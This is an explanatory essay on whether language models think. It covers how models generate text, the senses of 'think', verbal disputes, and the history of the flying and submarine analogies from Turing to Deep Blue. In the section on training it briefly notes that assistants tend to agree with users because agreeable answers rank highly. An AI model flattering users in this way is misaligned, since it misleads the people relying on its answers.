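# Do language models think? Human vocabulary and the flying analogy in descriptions of AI

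## What is being asked when someone asks whether a language model thinks?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are assistants built on such models. They answer questions, write software and solve mathematical problems, and people routinely describe them with words such as "think", "know", "understand", "want" and "decide". Philosophers, computer scientists and journalists disagree about whether those words fit. Some hold that a model thinks much as a person does, some that it thinks in its own way, and others that the word is wrong and misleads the public. People on every side compare language models to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings.

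The question is difficult partly because there is no agreed scientific standard for thinking to check a language model against. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, said on WBUR's radio series *Brainwaves* that thinking is "not really a scientific term", and that people's notion of it has changed a good deal, often in response to AI. In the 1950s and 1960s, many researchers took thinking to be conscious logical deduction and programmed computers accordingly. The programs handled real problems poorly, and this view of thinking lost much of its appeal. Anyone who asks whether a language model thinks therefore has to say what would count as thinking.

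### How a language model produces text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a number from a fixed list. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers without technical training, says this list usually contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model turns each token into a long row of numbers and passes the rows through a stack of layers, from a dozen to more than a hundred. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, so that "bank" gets a different row of numbers after "river" than after "deposited money at the". After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token on the list. In Barolo's example, "participants" might get 8 per cent after the words "The study found that", "women" 6 and "men" 5, with the rest spread over thousands of other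 tokens. The program picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again.

The probabilities come from training, not from grammar rules or facts, such as the capital of France, that developers enter by hand. Developers run the model over trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web, and hide what comes next at each position. An algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that token slightly more probable.

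This produces a base model, which only continues text, so it may treat an instruction as the opening of a document. To make an assistant, developers train the model further on instructions paired with good responses. They then ask people to rank answers to the same question, train a second network to predict the rankings, and adjust the model towards answers that the second network scores highly. Much of an assistant's conversational manner comes from this stage. As Barolo notes, much of its tendency to agree with users does too, because agreeable answers rank highly.

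A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. An ordinary model puts every token through the same number of layers, however hard the question, so it can do little computation if it has to answer at once. Researchers found that when they showed a model a few examples with the steps written out, it wrote steps of its own and got more answers right. Each new token becomes input to the next calculation, so the model can use the text as scratch paper. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites theoretical work showing that a model of the usual design cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, and that every extra token extends what it can compute. Developers now train reasoning models to write out steps without examples, by rewarding correct final answers in mathematics, coding and other fields where a program can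 check them. Researchers call the text before the answer "intermediate tokens" or a "chain of thought", and products often display it under the heading "thinking".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, gives an example, adapted from real responses, of two models answering a riddle. The riddle asks for something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without intermediate tokens answered "a sugar cube" and explained that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning model first produced about two hundred words that included a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates, and then answered "a coffee bean". That answer is right, although the working text is somewhat untidy and at one point accepts the pencil and the candle for a reason that ought to count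 against them.

In technical writing, "reasoning" can mean only producing intermediate text before the solution. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) traces this usage to the paper that made chains of thought popular. By that definition, every reasoning model reasons. An engineer who says the model "thought for forty seconds" may mean only that it produced text for that long, and no one need object to that. The problem arises when a listener thinks the engineer is claiming more.

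### Anthropomorphism and the opposite mistake

Critics of this vocabulary call it anthropomorphic, meaning that it attributes human traits to something that is not human. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) use the term whether or not the system's design or behaviour warrants the attribution. They add that a psychological description of a machine is not necessarily mistaken. Calling a description anthropomorphic therefore does not settle whether it is true.

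Researchers who study animal behaviour have already had to decide when human terms apply. Giancotti, in *There Is Thinking and There Is Thinking and There Is Thinking*, quotes the primatologist Frans de Waal on chimpanzees that seem to give false alarms to distract others from stolen food. "It is trying to deceive them" is an anthropomorphic description, but it yields predictions that observation can test. Observation can also show that a human description is wrong, as when a rhesus monkey bares its teeth and looks delighted but is in fact intimidated. Giancotti concedes that the parallel is limited, because de Waal could rely on the common ancestry of people and apes, whereas people and language models have no common ancestry.

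The error, then, is to attribute a human trait without enough evidence, and fluent text makes that very easy. Language researchers writing for The Conversation gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, the opening "Peanut butter and feathers taste great together because", and it generated an explanation that both have a nutty flavour. People are used to fluent sentences coming from someone with an opinion based on some experience, so they automatically imagine such a person behind the text. GPT-3 is long out of date, and we can learn little about current models from its mistake. But Freire and colleagues suggest that readers may keep imagining a person even when they know they are talking to a computer.

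The opposite error is anthropocentric bias, which means denying that a system has an ability because it does not show or realise that ability as humans do. Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms. In one, people treat every failure as proof that the ability is missing. For example, researchers tested whether models track English grammar by asking them which was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and by comparing the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the answers did, so the question partly measured skill at answering questions about grammar. In the other form, people dismiss a success because the mechanism behind it is not human, although a network with a general method for addition can add even if no schoolchild uses that method.

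Someone might object that humans are the only undisputed case of thought expressed in language, so the human way of thinking is the only standard available. Millière and Rathkopf accept it as a starting point but reject turning it into a list of requirements. I think that distinction is sound, though it leaves open how far a process can differ from the human one before the word "thinking" stops being useful.

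### Three senses of "thinks"

Take the sentence "The model thought about the problem and found the proof." It can make three quite different claims.

In the performance sense, saying that the model thought means that it got a result a person would have had to think to get. The evidence is public. Mathematicians or proof-checking software can establish whether the proof is correct, and a search may show whether it was already in the training data. Testers can also try similar problems, or add an irrelevant detail to the same problem, which can lower a model's accuracy considerably, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, under conditions like those of the competition. In this sense, such statements have been true of some models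 for over a year.

In the process sense, saying that the model thought means that it reached the proof by a certain kind of inner activity. A correct proof does not establish this, because different activities can produce the same text. Millière and Rathkopf compare a giant table of memorised sums with a general procedure for adding, which return the same answers until somebody asks for a sum that is not in the table. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, are more specific about the activity. They say that thinking involves transitions between thoughts, and that inference and association are different kinds of transition. A person who believes that it rained last night may infer that the ground is wet because the first belief supports the second, whereas in an association one idea merely brings another to mind. They argue that if language models think at all, they think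 only by association.

They also warn against drawing conclusions about how a system does something from the fact that it can do it. Human vision involves inference because it has to work out what is out there from ambiguous light, but nobody supposes that the person, rather than the early visual system, performs those inferences. Similarly, a model could have an ability that involves inference even though the model as a whole infers nothing.

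Evidence about a model's process has to come largely from inside the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates what a model says or does from the question of whether its internal processes deserve names like "thinking", and points to interpretability research, the study of what a network's internal numbers encode and how the network uses them. For the proof, a researcher might look for an internal trace of some intermediate result, disable it, and see whether the steps that depend on it fail while the others still work. Whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it may have no single answer. Millière and Rathkopf describe networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) that contained both a general algorithm and a store of memorised answers, with the memorised answers getting in the way. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related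 complaint about critics who infer from failures on particular puzzles that models do not think, an inference that works only if thought is all or nothing.

In the experience sense, the model thought if there was something it was like for it to work on the problem, as there is for a person who is stuck and then suddenly sees the way through. Whether the proof is correct has no bearing on this. Facts about the machinery bear on it only through a theory of which machinery gives rise to experience, and no such theory is generally accepted. The model's own testimony is weak evidence too. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) observes that a line in the working text such as "I am uncertain about this step" has the form of a report on an inner state, but models train on human writing, which contains countless lines of that form. The same work relies on the philosopher Ned Block's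 distinction between information being available for reasoning and speech and something being felt, so establishing the first leaves the second open. Gottlieb and colleagues assume that thinking can be entirely nonconscious, but for a philosopher who denies that, only the experience sense matters.

People can also think in one sense but not in another. A student who copies out a proof has the performance without the process, while one who knows the material but panics in an exam may go through much of the process and have nothing to hand in.

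### Disputes about facts and disputes about words

Whether the English verb "think" covers what the model did is a question about a word, unlike the factual question of whether the model copied its proof from the training data. The philosopher David Chalmers illustrates the difference in *Verbal Disputes* with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. He passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel but never gets behind it. Everybody present agrees about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment, but they still argue about whether the man went round the squirrel.

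Chalmers proposes banning the disputed word and its synonyms to see whether the parties still disagree about anything. Suppose that two mathematicians, Ruth and Omar, have a complete account of how the model produced its proof. They agree that the proof is new and correct, that the model used general methods, and that it felt nothing. Ruth says that the model thought. Omar says that it did not, because nothing counts as thinking unless someone experiences it. If they can't use the word "think" or its synonyms, they no longer disagree about the model. Suppose instead that Omar believes the model stitched the proof together from two papers in its training data, and Ruth believes it did not. They would still disagree without the word, and someone could investigate by looking for the papers.

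Chalmers allows that real disputes are often partly verbal and partly factual. He also insists that whether a dispute over a sentence is verbal or factual depends on what the particular disputants already agree about, so nobody can dismiss "Do language models think?" once and for all as a quibble over words. The test may also fail for some concepts, plausibly including experience, that are so basic that people can't state a real disagreement about them once the word is banned.

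An argument on the internet forum Hacker News, which Giancotti recounts, mixes questions about words with a question of fact. A blogger had objected to using words like "thinking" for what he regards as mathematical functions. A leading commenter accepted that models are functions but wanted a higher-level vocabulary for what these particular functions do. Another wanted a new verb, arguing that "thinking" was "stretching the word to breaking point" while talk of picking the next word undersold what models do. Much of this is about English, but one commenter also claimed that such words, though harmless among computer scientists, would mislead the public. That is a factual claim about readers, which remains even if the verb is banned, and studies of readers can test it.

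People can also seem to agree when they mean different things. An engineer and a customer may both say that a product thinks, when the engineer means that it produces intermediate tokens and the customer means that it weighs things up as an adviser would. Since they don't argue, neither has a reason to notice the difference.

### What hangs on the verb

Chalmers points out that some verbal questions have serious consequences. What counts as murder is partly a question of how we use the word, and a defendant's future may depend on the answer. Saying that a language model "thinks" has less serious consequences, but people do act on it. They have long attributed minds to storms and cars, but with AI systems, as Freire and colleagues stress, they also follow the advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that some users trust wrong answers because they are fluently and confidently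 worded, and a "thinking" label gives those users another reason to trust them.

The verb also shapes expectations. A client who hears that a model "thought about" a contract will probably expect it to have noticed what a careful lawyer would notice, and to do as well on the next contract. That expectation relies on the process sense of the verb, but the speaker may have had evidence only of performance, perhaps on a single document. Someone who hears instead that the system "only predicts words" may conclude that it could not find a flaw in a bank's software, and so leave a flaw it found unrepaired.

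The choice of words can also affect who gets blamed. "The system decided to refuse the loan" names a program where a sentence about a decision normally names a person, and it doesn't mention the bank that chose the program and set its terms. Editors now have to rule on such sentences, and the Associated Press issued guidance on the language of AI in September 2026. The wording matters more immediately to a rejected applicant, because it affects whom she thinks she can complain to.

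## Where do the flying and swimming comparisons come from?

Writers were comparing thinking machines with flying machines some sixty years before ChatGPT, and they have used the comparison to make four different points. Some use it to show that "Can machines think?" is only a question about words. Others argue that a machine can think without working like a brain, since an aeroplane flies without working like a bird. Some AI researchers take it as engineering advice to look for the principles behind intelligence and stop imitating people. Sceptics have used it to warn that a machine may get the same result as a person by another method, and lack the other abilities that the result would indicate in a person. Two of the best-known quotations also circulate in wording that changes their meaning.

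### Turing on the word "think"

The British mathematician Alan Turing opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question that all the later writers argue about, "Can machines think?", but gave it up within a paragraph. He wrote that if the ordinary use of "machine" and "think" fixed their meaning, the question should be answered by a survey such as a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with a game, now called the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and tries to work out which is which. Most readers take one player to be a person and the other to be a machine pretending to be one.

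Later in the paper he called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", a phrase that American Heritage quotes. But he also predicted that by the end of the century usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that a person could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. An essay on the paper in The New Atlantis links this change to the machines' success at answering questions in a human-like way. His two remarks are compatible, because a meaningless question can acquire a meaning once speakers settle on a use for the word. In 2026 people often speak of machines thinking, but they can still expect to be contradicted.

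Turing also raised the objection that a machine might fail his game even though it was doing something that should be called thinking, because what it did was very different from what people do. He considered this a strong objection, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well. Playing well would therefore count in a machine's favour, but a machine that failed might still be thinking in some other way. Later writers use the aeroplane to make the same allowance for unfamiliar kinds of thinking. Turing mentions an aeroplane nearby in the text, but only to say that nobody should penalise a man for losing a race against one.

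Turing objected to the demand that a machine must feel something before it counts as thinking. As Russell and Norvig recount in *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter in the second edition of their AI textbook, Geoffrey Jefferson had declared in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that people have no direct evidence of one another's inner states either, and rely on "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined a machine that could answer questions about its sonnet, explaining, for example, that "a spring day" wouldn't scan in place of "a summer's day". Turing expected Jefferson to extend the convention to such a machine. Assistants built on language models now routinely hold such conversations, but many people still don't extend the convention to them.

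Turing had set aside the question of whether machines can think, but it remained associated with him. The New Atlantis notes that when James Newman reprinted Turing's paper in an anthology, Newman changed its title to "Can a Machine Think?" without telling readers.

### Submarines, ships and the verb "swim"

The swimming comparison comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. In *The threats to computing science*, a keynote address for a conference in Austin, Texas, Dijkstra (1984) wrote that the question of whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". In the version most people know, the question of whether a computer can think is "no more interesting than the question ...". The quotation site Quotewise gives that version, while The Build's *quote of the day* has "a machine" instead of "a computer".

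By "relevant", Dijkstra meant relevant to the work of computing science. He complained in the address that the field had started out very unsure of its subject and that its founders had made matters worse. John von Neumann had compared computers with brains in analogies "sufficiently wild to be worthy of a medieval thinker", and Turing had looked for criteria of machine thought. Dijkstra thought the field's real task was to design programs without getting lost in complexities of the programmer's own making. Asking whether the machine thinks doesn't help with that. The popular wording makes his remark about one discipline's priorities sound like a judgment on the question in general.

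People on both sides of the argument over language models quote Dijkstra's line. Those who believe that models think can point out that a submarine moves through water well, whatever we call it, while those who disagree can point out that submarines don't swim. Dijkstra's text gives little support to either side, because he offered no opinion on whether machines think. It supports the reading that the question isn't worth a computing scientist's time.

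He did object to the vocabulary. Later in the same address he accused the computer industry of misleading the public, citing a company that advertised "Thought Processors". In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* he argued that computers were a radical novelty and that people were trying to plan for them in "yesterday's vocabulary". In *Computing Science* he remembered the field's early years as a time of "rampant anthropomorphism" and described anthropomorphizing inanimate objects as a symptom of professional immaturity. So he is an odd authority for a company to cite in defence of a "thinking" label. His position is consistent, because the question of whether machines think can be useless to computing science while careless use of the word "think" does harm outside the field.

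Russell and Norvig compared "Can machines think?" with "Can machines fly?" and "Can machines swim?" They observed that most English speakers say machines can fly, because aeroplanes do, but not that they can swim, because boats and submarines only move through the water. The answers make no difference to the people who design aircraft and ships. Russell and Norvig suggest the answers differ because "swim" has come to mean moving through water by moving parts of the body, whereas "fly" has no such restriction. A footnote adds that the Russian equivalent of "swim" does apply to ships. When they wrote, thinking machines had been a practical possibility for only about fifty years, which they thought was too short a time for English speakers to settle what "think" means. The linguist Noam Chomsky has also treated whether machines fly or swim as a choice about words.

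The Russian example is the best evidence for this view, since describing a ship in Russian doesn't change what the ship does. But people who accept that the matter is verbal can still disagree about the rule for using the word. In November 2025 a Hacker News commenter called Symmetry posted the popular version of Dijkstra's line, and another commenter, oergiR, replied that in English both "swim" and "think" need a living subject. Under Russell and Norvig's rule, the word depends on how the subject moves. A robot fish that drives itself along by waving its tail swims by their rule but not by oergiR's, and English speakers seem happy to say that it swims. The difference matters more for "think", because we need to find out how a language model works only if the word depends on the method.

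Russell and Norvig don't treat the question as only a matter of word usage, either. Later in the chapter they point out that chemists accepted artificial urea as urea because it had the right physical properties, while a wine chemically identical to Château Latour would still not be Château Latour, because it came from the wrong place. Convention seems to decide whether a thing's behaviour or its origin matters, and there is no such convention yet for artificial minds. They conclude that whether mental processes are more like urea or more like the wine depends on one's theory of mental states.

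### What aircraft designers stopped copying

The engineering argument is older than Dijkstra's remark. Paul Armer, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, made it in "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines", an essay of the early 1960s. Creative Computing, an anthology for computer hobbyists, reprinted the passage in 1977. Paraphrasing Leonardo da Vinci, Armer wrote that people would be able to build a flying machine once they understood the natural laws that govern a bird's flight. He admitted that inventors had wasted a good deal of time on flapping wings. By the same reasoning, anyone who wants to build a thinking machine should look for whatever laws govern thought, and need not copy the brain.

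The fullest version of the flying comparison is in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, a 1995 conference paper by Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford. One section is headed "On Computational Wings", which they reused as the title of a 1998 article in *Scientific American*. They argue that when nobody knew how birds flew, it made sense to copy as much of the bird as possible, if only to find out which parts mattered. So inventors attached beaks to their machines, and flapping wings appear in Leonardo's notebooks and in a 1911 textbook on aeroplane design. Around the turn of the century, somebody obtained an American patent for a feathered "flying suit".

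Hayes and Ford say that progress came when engineers set themselves separate goals. The Wright brothers dealt one at a time with lift, the ratio of power to weight, side-to-side stability, and control of pitch and yaw. They used box kites, a launching catapult and vertical fins, none of which a bird has. Experiments with artificial wings then revealed the principle of the aerofoil, the wing profile that produces lift. A bird's wing is too complicated and flexible for engineers to have found the principle by studying it, but once they knew it, they could see that a gull's wing was an aerofoil too. Hayes and Ford hope that computation will do the same for the study of thought, by supplying principles that apply equally to nervous systems and electronic computers.

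This history is slightly oversimplified. Wilbur Wright wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute in 1900 that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers built gliders with wings that twisted. They gave up only the aim of building a bird, and Hayes and Ford themselves say that aeronautical engineers still look to birds for ideas.

Hayes and Ford object to the Turing test because a machine that tries to pass it has to hide its strengths and imitate human weaknesses. The winning program in one competition sometimes mistyped a word deliberately, then backspaced and corrected it at the speed of a human typist. Hayes and Ford compare such tricks to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. They say that work on the test would produce "an artificial con artist", when machines that do what people can't would be far more useful. Russell and Norvig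 make a similar joke in their opening chapter, that aeronautical engineers don't aim to build machines that could fool pigeons.

Dresden Codak's *Artificial Flight and Other Myths*, a 2010 parody, reverses the comparison by having birds argue that artificial flight is a distant prospect. They say existing machines only glide, which is a far cry from reproducing the millions of cells in a wing. "Strong" artificial flight would have to pass the Tern Test by convincing an average bird that the machine is a bird. Yet the birds excuse penguins and ostriches, which can't fly, on the grounds that they have the gene for it. Their reasoning parallels anthropocentric bias, in which people take what their own species does as the standard and excuse members of the species who fail it.

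Advice on how to build a machine doesn't settle what to call it, but Hayes and Ford expected AI to produce "things that think", though perhaps not in a human way. They also expected science to change what counts as cognitive, just as physics changed the meaning of "energy". Turing had also predicted that usage would change, but he didn't attribute the change to a scientific theory. Decades later, in a talk about artificial flight, Ford (2019) was still making the comparison, suggesting that computation might be "the air that provides lift for the wings of thought". Science News' *Mind-Expanding Machines* reported that many AI researchers found Ford's advice controversial, and that many still hoped to build robots that would pass the Turing test.

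Language models don't fit this history neatly. Their designers didn't try to copy a brain cell by cell, just as successful aircraft designers didn't copy birds. But they trained the networks to imitate human writing, one token at a time, on a scale nobody had tried before. An engineer who strictly followed Hayes and Ford's advice would probably not have built a language model.

### Two conclusions from Deep Blue

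A 1996 chess match led to a sharp disagreement about what the comparison means. That February, Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a game to IBM's computer Deep Blue but won the match. A New York Times story, which The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, collected opinions on whether the machine had been thinking. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said it had, because it discarded useless moves instead of searching them all. The philosopher John Searle said that human intelligence required consciousness and compared the machine to his pocket calculator.

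In his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter treated chess as a creative activity comparable to music. He had once believed that the game required thought, but Deep Blue's success convinced him that a player could bypass deep thinking, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". He did not take that success as a sign that computers were becoming intelligent.

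Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997. According to *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (1997), IBM's website answered that question with "no", apparently because IBM took artificial intelligence to mean the simulation of human intelligence. A contributor to the Humanist email list replied, in *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, that by this logic the Wright brothers had not achieved artificial flight, since their aeroplane wasn't much like a bird.

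Drew McDermott, who taught artificial intelligence to university students, applied the comparison to thinking itself. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) wrote that denying that the machine really thinks about chess is like "saying an airplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its ...". He was answering commentators who said that Deep Blue understood nothing because it searched millions of move sequences "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that aren't intelligent, and that the firing of a single neuron is as blind as anything in a chess program. People also can't report how they think. If a grandmaster unconsciously compared the board with 10,000 positions he had studied until the right one occurred to him, spectators would call it insight, but if they saw a computer laboriously making the same comparisons,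 they would call it blind.

McDermott's claim was narrower than people often assume. The New York Times printed a shorter version of his article under the title "Yes, Computers Can Think", and the blog Afflictor uses his sentence as a headline without the words "about chess". The omission matters because McDermott also wrote that Deep Blue was not actually intelligent. It could win a game but couldn't pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. He concluded that it was "a little bit" intelligent. He used the aeroplane comparison to answer the objection that a machine can't be thinking if it works differently from a person, not to show that a chess computer has a mind like a person's.

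Hofstadter and McDermott both compared Deep Blue to an aeroplane, but they disagreed about which part of the comparison stood for thinking. Hofstadter likened thinking to flapping, because he saw it as one way of finding a good chess move and Deep Blue used another. McDermott likened thinking to flying, with the search through millions of positions as just one type of wing. Each man had decided what counted as thinking before he made the comparison, so it can't show which of them was right.

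### What the comparison says about language models

Both arguments are easy to apply to language models. A defender of the word "thinks" can follow McDermott and say that a model which finds a proof has thought about mathematics, even if it did so by computing token probabilities. A sceptic can follow Hofstadter and say that the model has shown that some proofs don't need thought. Harder proofs won't settle the disagreement, because the defender will count them as harder thinking and the sceptic will conclude that they didn't need thought either.

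Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that advanced AI could destroy humanity, distinguish predictions about what machines can do from claims that no result could disprove. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online companion to their 2025 book, they reject both treating AI as human and treating it as a "mere machine". Some people used to predict that a computer could never draw a picture that a fairly knowledgeable audience would mistake for human art, and they turned out to be wrong. Other people say that what a computer draws can never be true art, which no picture could disprove. "No machine will ever fly" was also a prediction, one that the Wright brothers could refute. The position of Dresden Codak's birds is harder to refute, because they can keep requiring more of real flight as machines improve.

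Enthusiasts take the comparison too far in a different way. The Future of Life Institute quotes the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who observes that the speed of the fastest birds did not limit aeroplanes and predicts that artificial minds will be faster, more accurate and "more aware" than human ones. Aeroplanes do show that machines can exceed the best performance found in nature. But they surpassed birds in speed and altitude, which people could already measure in both, and an aeroplane's speed has no bearing on how aware a machine will be.

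Hayes and Ford had noticed that aeroplanes overtook birds in some abilities but not others. Aeroplanes fly at three times the speed of sound, they wrote, but they doubted that one would ever land on a branch or scoop a swimming fish out of the sea. Passengers don't expect an aeroplane to do these things, because they have long known what aeroplanes can and can't do. People have had much less time to learn which of a lawyer's other abilities a language model has if it can summarise a contract competently.

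## Is thinking enough like flying for the comparison to work?

Defenders of the word "thinks" seldom set out the argument behind the aeroplane comparison step by step. It comes to something like this:

1. Aeroplanes fly, although they don't flap their wings.
2. Whether something thinks, like whether it flies, depends on what it achieves and not on how it achieves it.
3. A language model achieves what people achieve by thinking.
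4. So the language model thinks.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Nobody doubts that aeroplanes fly, but whether something counts as flying depends a little on how it stays in the air. A cable car carries people through the air, but nobody says that it flies, because a cable holds it up. Flying still includes the varied methods of bees, bats, helicopters and jets. Someone who wants thinking to include equally varied methods still has to say which methods it would exclude.

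"Think" also differs from "fly" because people can think without achieving anything. A mathematician who works on a conjecture for a year and gets nowhere has thought about it, whereas an aeroplane that never leaves the runway hasn't flown. People can also get the result without thinking, as a student does by copying out a proof. Other verbs also depend on what causes the visible movement. The philosopher Ned Block points out that the motions of a throw might, with a different mental cause, be a dance to get the ants off.

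Language models have produced some of the results that people get by thinking, such as solutions to olympiad problems. But flying is a single achievement, while thinking has many kinds of results, including proofs, plans, changes of mind and decisions about whether to marry. A machine can match people on some of these and not on others, so the third premise is true or false only once someone specifies which results count.

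### One formula for an albatross and an airliner

English speakers had good reasons to extend "fly" to aeroplanes. Anyone standing nearby could see whether the machine had left the ground, and engineers then found that one theory explains what keeps both birds and aeroplanes in the air.

Tennekes (2009), in *The Simple Science of Flight*, derives the central formula from Newton's laws. A wing stays up by pushing air down. The mass of air that flows around it each second is proportional to the density of the air (ρ), the area of the wing (S) and the speed of flight (V). The wing gives that air a downward speed, which is proportional to V again and to the angle at which the wing meets the air. Multiplying the mass by the downward speed gives a lift proportional to ρV²S, and in level flight the lift has to equal the weight (W). Birds and aeroplanes on long journeys hold their wings at roughly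 the same angle, about 6 degrees, and for that angle Tennekes gives

W/S = 0.3 ρV².

The left-hand side is the wing loading, the weight each square metre of wing carries. The 0.3 is half of 0.6, a typical lift coefficient in the standard equation that engineering students learn from exercises such as *Worked Examples*.

| | Wandering albatross | Boeing 747-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 87 newtons (about 9 kg) | 3 million newtons (about 300 tonnes) |
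| Wing area | 0.62 m² | 511 m² |
| Wing loading | 140 newtons per m² | 5,860 newtons per m² |
| Air density | 1.25 kg per m³, at sea level | 0.3125 kg per m³, at 12 km |
| Cruising speed | 19 m per second | 250 m per second |

At the airliner's speed of 250 metres per second, in air with a density of 0.3125 kilograms per cubic metre, the wing loading is 0.3 × 0.3125 × 250², or about 5,860 newtons per square metre. Multiplying that by the wing area of 511 square metres gives just under 3 million newtons, about what a 747-200 weighs halfway through a long flight. The albatross weighs 87 newtons and has 0.62 square metres of wing, so its wing loading is about 140 newtons per square metre. At sea level, 0.3ρ is 0.375, so V² is about 374 and V is about 19 metres per second. The airliner's wings carry 42 times as much weight per square metre, in air a quarter as dense, so it has to fly about √(42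 × 4), or 13, times as fast.

The airliner is the better test because its weight is known independently, while the albatross's speed was calculated with the formula. Tennekes also reports where the formula is wrong. Small birds hurrying to migrate may fly at twice the speed that takes the least muscle power. A fruit fly flies at about a third of the speed on his chart, because air is more like syrup to such a small animal.

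Wing area enters the lift formula in the same way whether the wing is made of feathers or metal. The word "flight" therefore describes something birds and aeroplanes both do. If English speakers had kept "fly" for animals, engineers would have needed another verb for it.

### The missing theory of thinking

A theory that did the same for thinking would have to identify something that people and machines share, and predict from it what each can do. The several candidates differ about what sort of thing such a theory should describe.

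Many cognitive scientists favour the view that thinking is computation. Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, notes that every physical system can count as a computer, so it has been "less than clear" what the view amounts to. Chalmers (2011), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, accepts that even digestion carries out some computation, but replies that very few systems carry out any particular complex one. He argues that anything that carries out certain computations has a mind. This would give people and machines something in common, but researchers would need to identify those computations before they could check whether a language model carries them out.

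Herbert Simon and Allen Newell explained intelligence in terms of search. If each step in a problem multiplies the possibilities by ten, a solver that tries them all is soon overwhelmed, and they held that intelligence consists in preventing this. Block objects in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that humans may only delay it long enough to deal with the problems they usually meet. If so, a strict version of their test would not count humans as intelligent.

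Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, denies that any program could be what thinkers have in common. He believes a thinking machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's, and he leaves it to science to find out what those powers are. In his view, thought probably depends on biochemistry as closely as milk production does. So these writers disagree even on whether to look at the program or at the material that runs it. None of the proposals lets anyone measure a person and a language model and calculate what each will do next, as Tennekes's formula does for flying.

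### What functionalism requires of the inside

Functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, is the philosophical theory closest to the second premise. The belief that it is raining, for example, is whatever state is caused by seeing or hearing rain and causes a person who wants to stay dry to pick up an umbrella. This definition doesn't require neurons, so a state of a silicon chip could play the same part, just as a clock can keep time with a pendulum or a quartz crystal. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, and it is the part of the flying comparison that functionalists accept.

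Functionalism grew out of the failure of a simpler theory, behaviourism, which defined mental states by behaviour alone. Block repeats a standard objection to behaviourism. A behaviourist might say that wanting an ice cream means being disposed to grasp one when it is offered. But a person who wants an ice cream won't grasp it if he suspects it is a tube of axle grease offered as a joke, or if he'd rather not owe anybody a favour. What he does depends on his other beliefs and desires, so a definition of the desire has to mention them. *Troubles with Functionalism* traces the simplest functionalist theory to Hilary Putnam. In that theory, a table lists the states of an abstract computer with their inputs and outputs, and each mental state is one of the states in the table.

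A functionalist can therefore reject the argument about language models without objecting to what the models are made of. On this theory, thinking consists of states that affect one another in the right ways, and a correct proof is at most evidence that such states exist. If a mathematician discovers that a lemma is false, she stops believing the results that depended on it. A functionalist would want to know whether anything in the model changes in a similar way when someone points out that the lemma is false.

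The similarity need not be close. Block imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds work on different engineering principles. Humans might draw conclusions directly from English sentences, for instance, while the Martians first translate them into logical notation. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians weren't intelligent.

### Is a language model an aeroplane or a flight simulator?

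Someone who compares a language model to an aeroplane assumes that it isn't more like a flight simulator. A good simulator reproduces the behaviour of an aircraft in detail, but it doesn't fly. Searle wrote that nobody supposes "a computer simulation of a rainstorm will leave us all drenched", and he saw no more reason to suppose that a simulation of understanding understands anything.

Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, adds an explanation of why people make an exception for minds. A computer model of the solar system can match the planets' movements as closely as anyone likes, yet nothing in it orbits anything. Someone fooled by a virtual-reality version can take off the goggles and see that nothing is moving. Nobody can check a program for thinking in this way because thinking, unlike movement, can be observed only by the thinker. Harnad believes that if people could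 see what was missing, they would find the idea of a thinking program as odd as the idea of a flying one.

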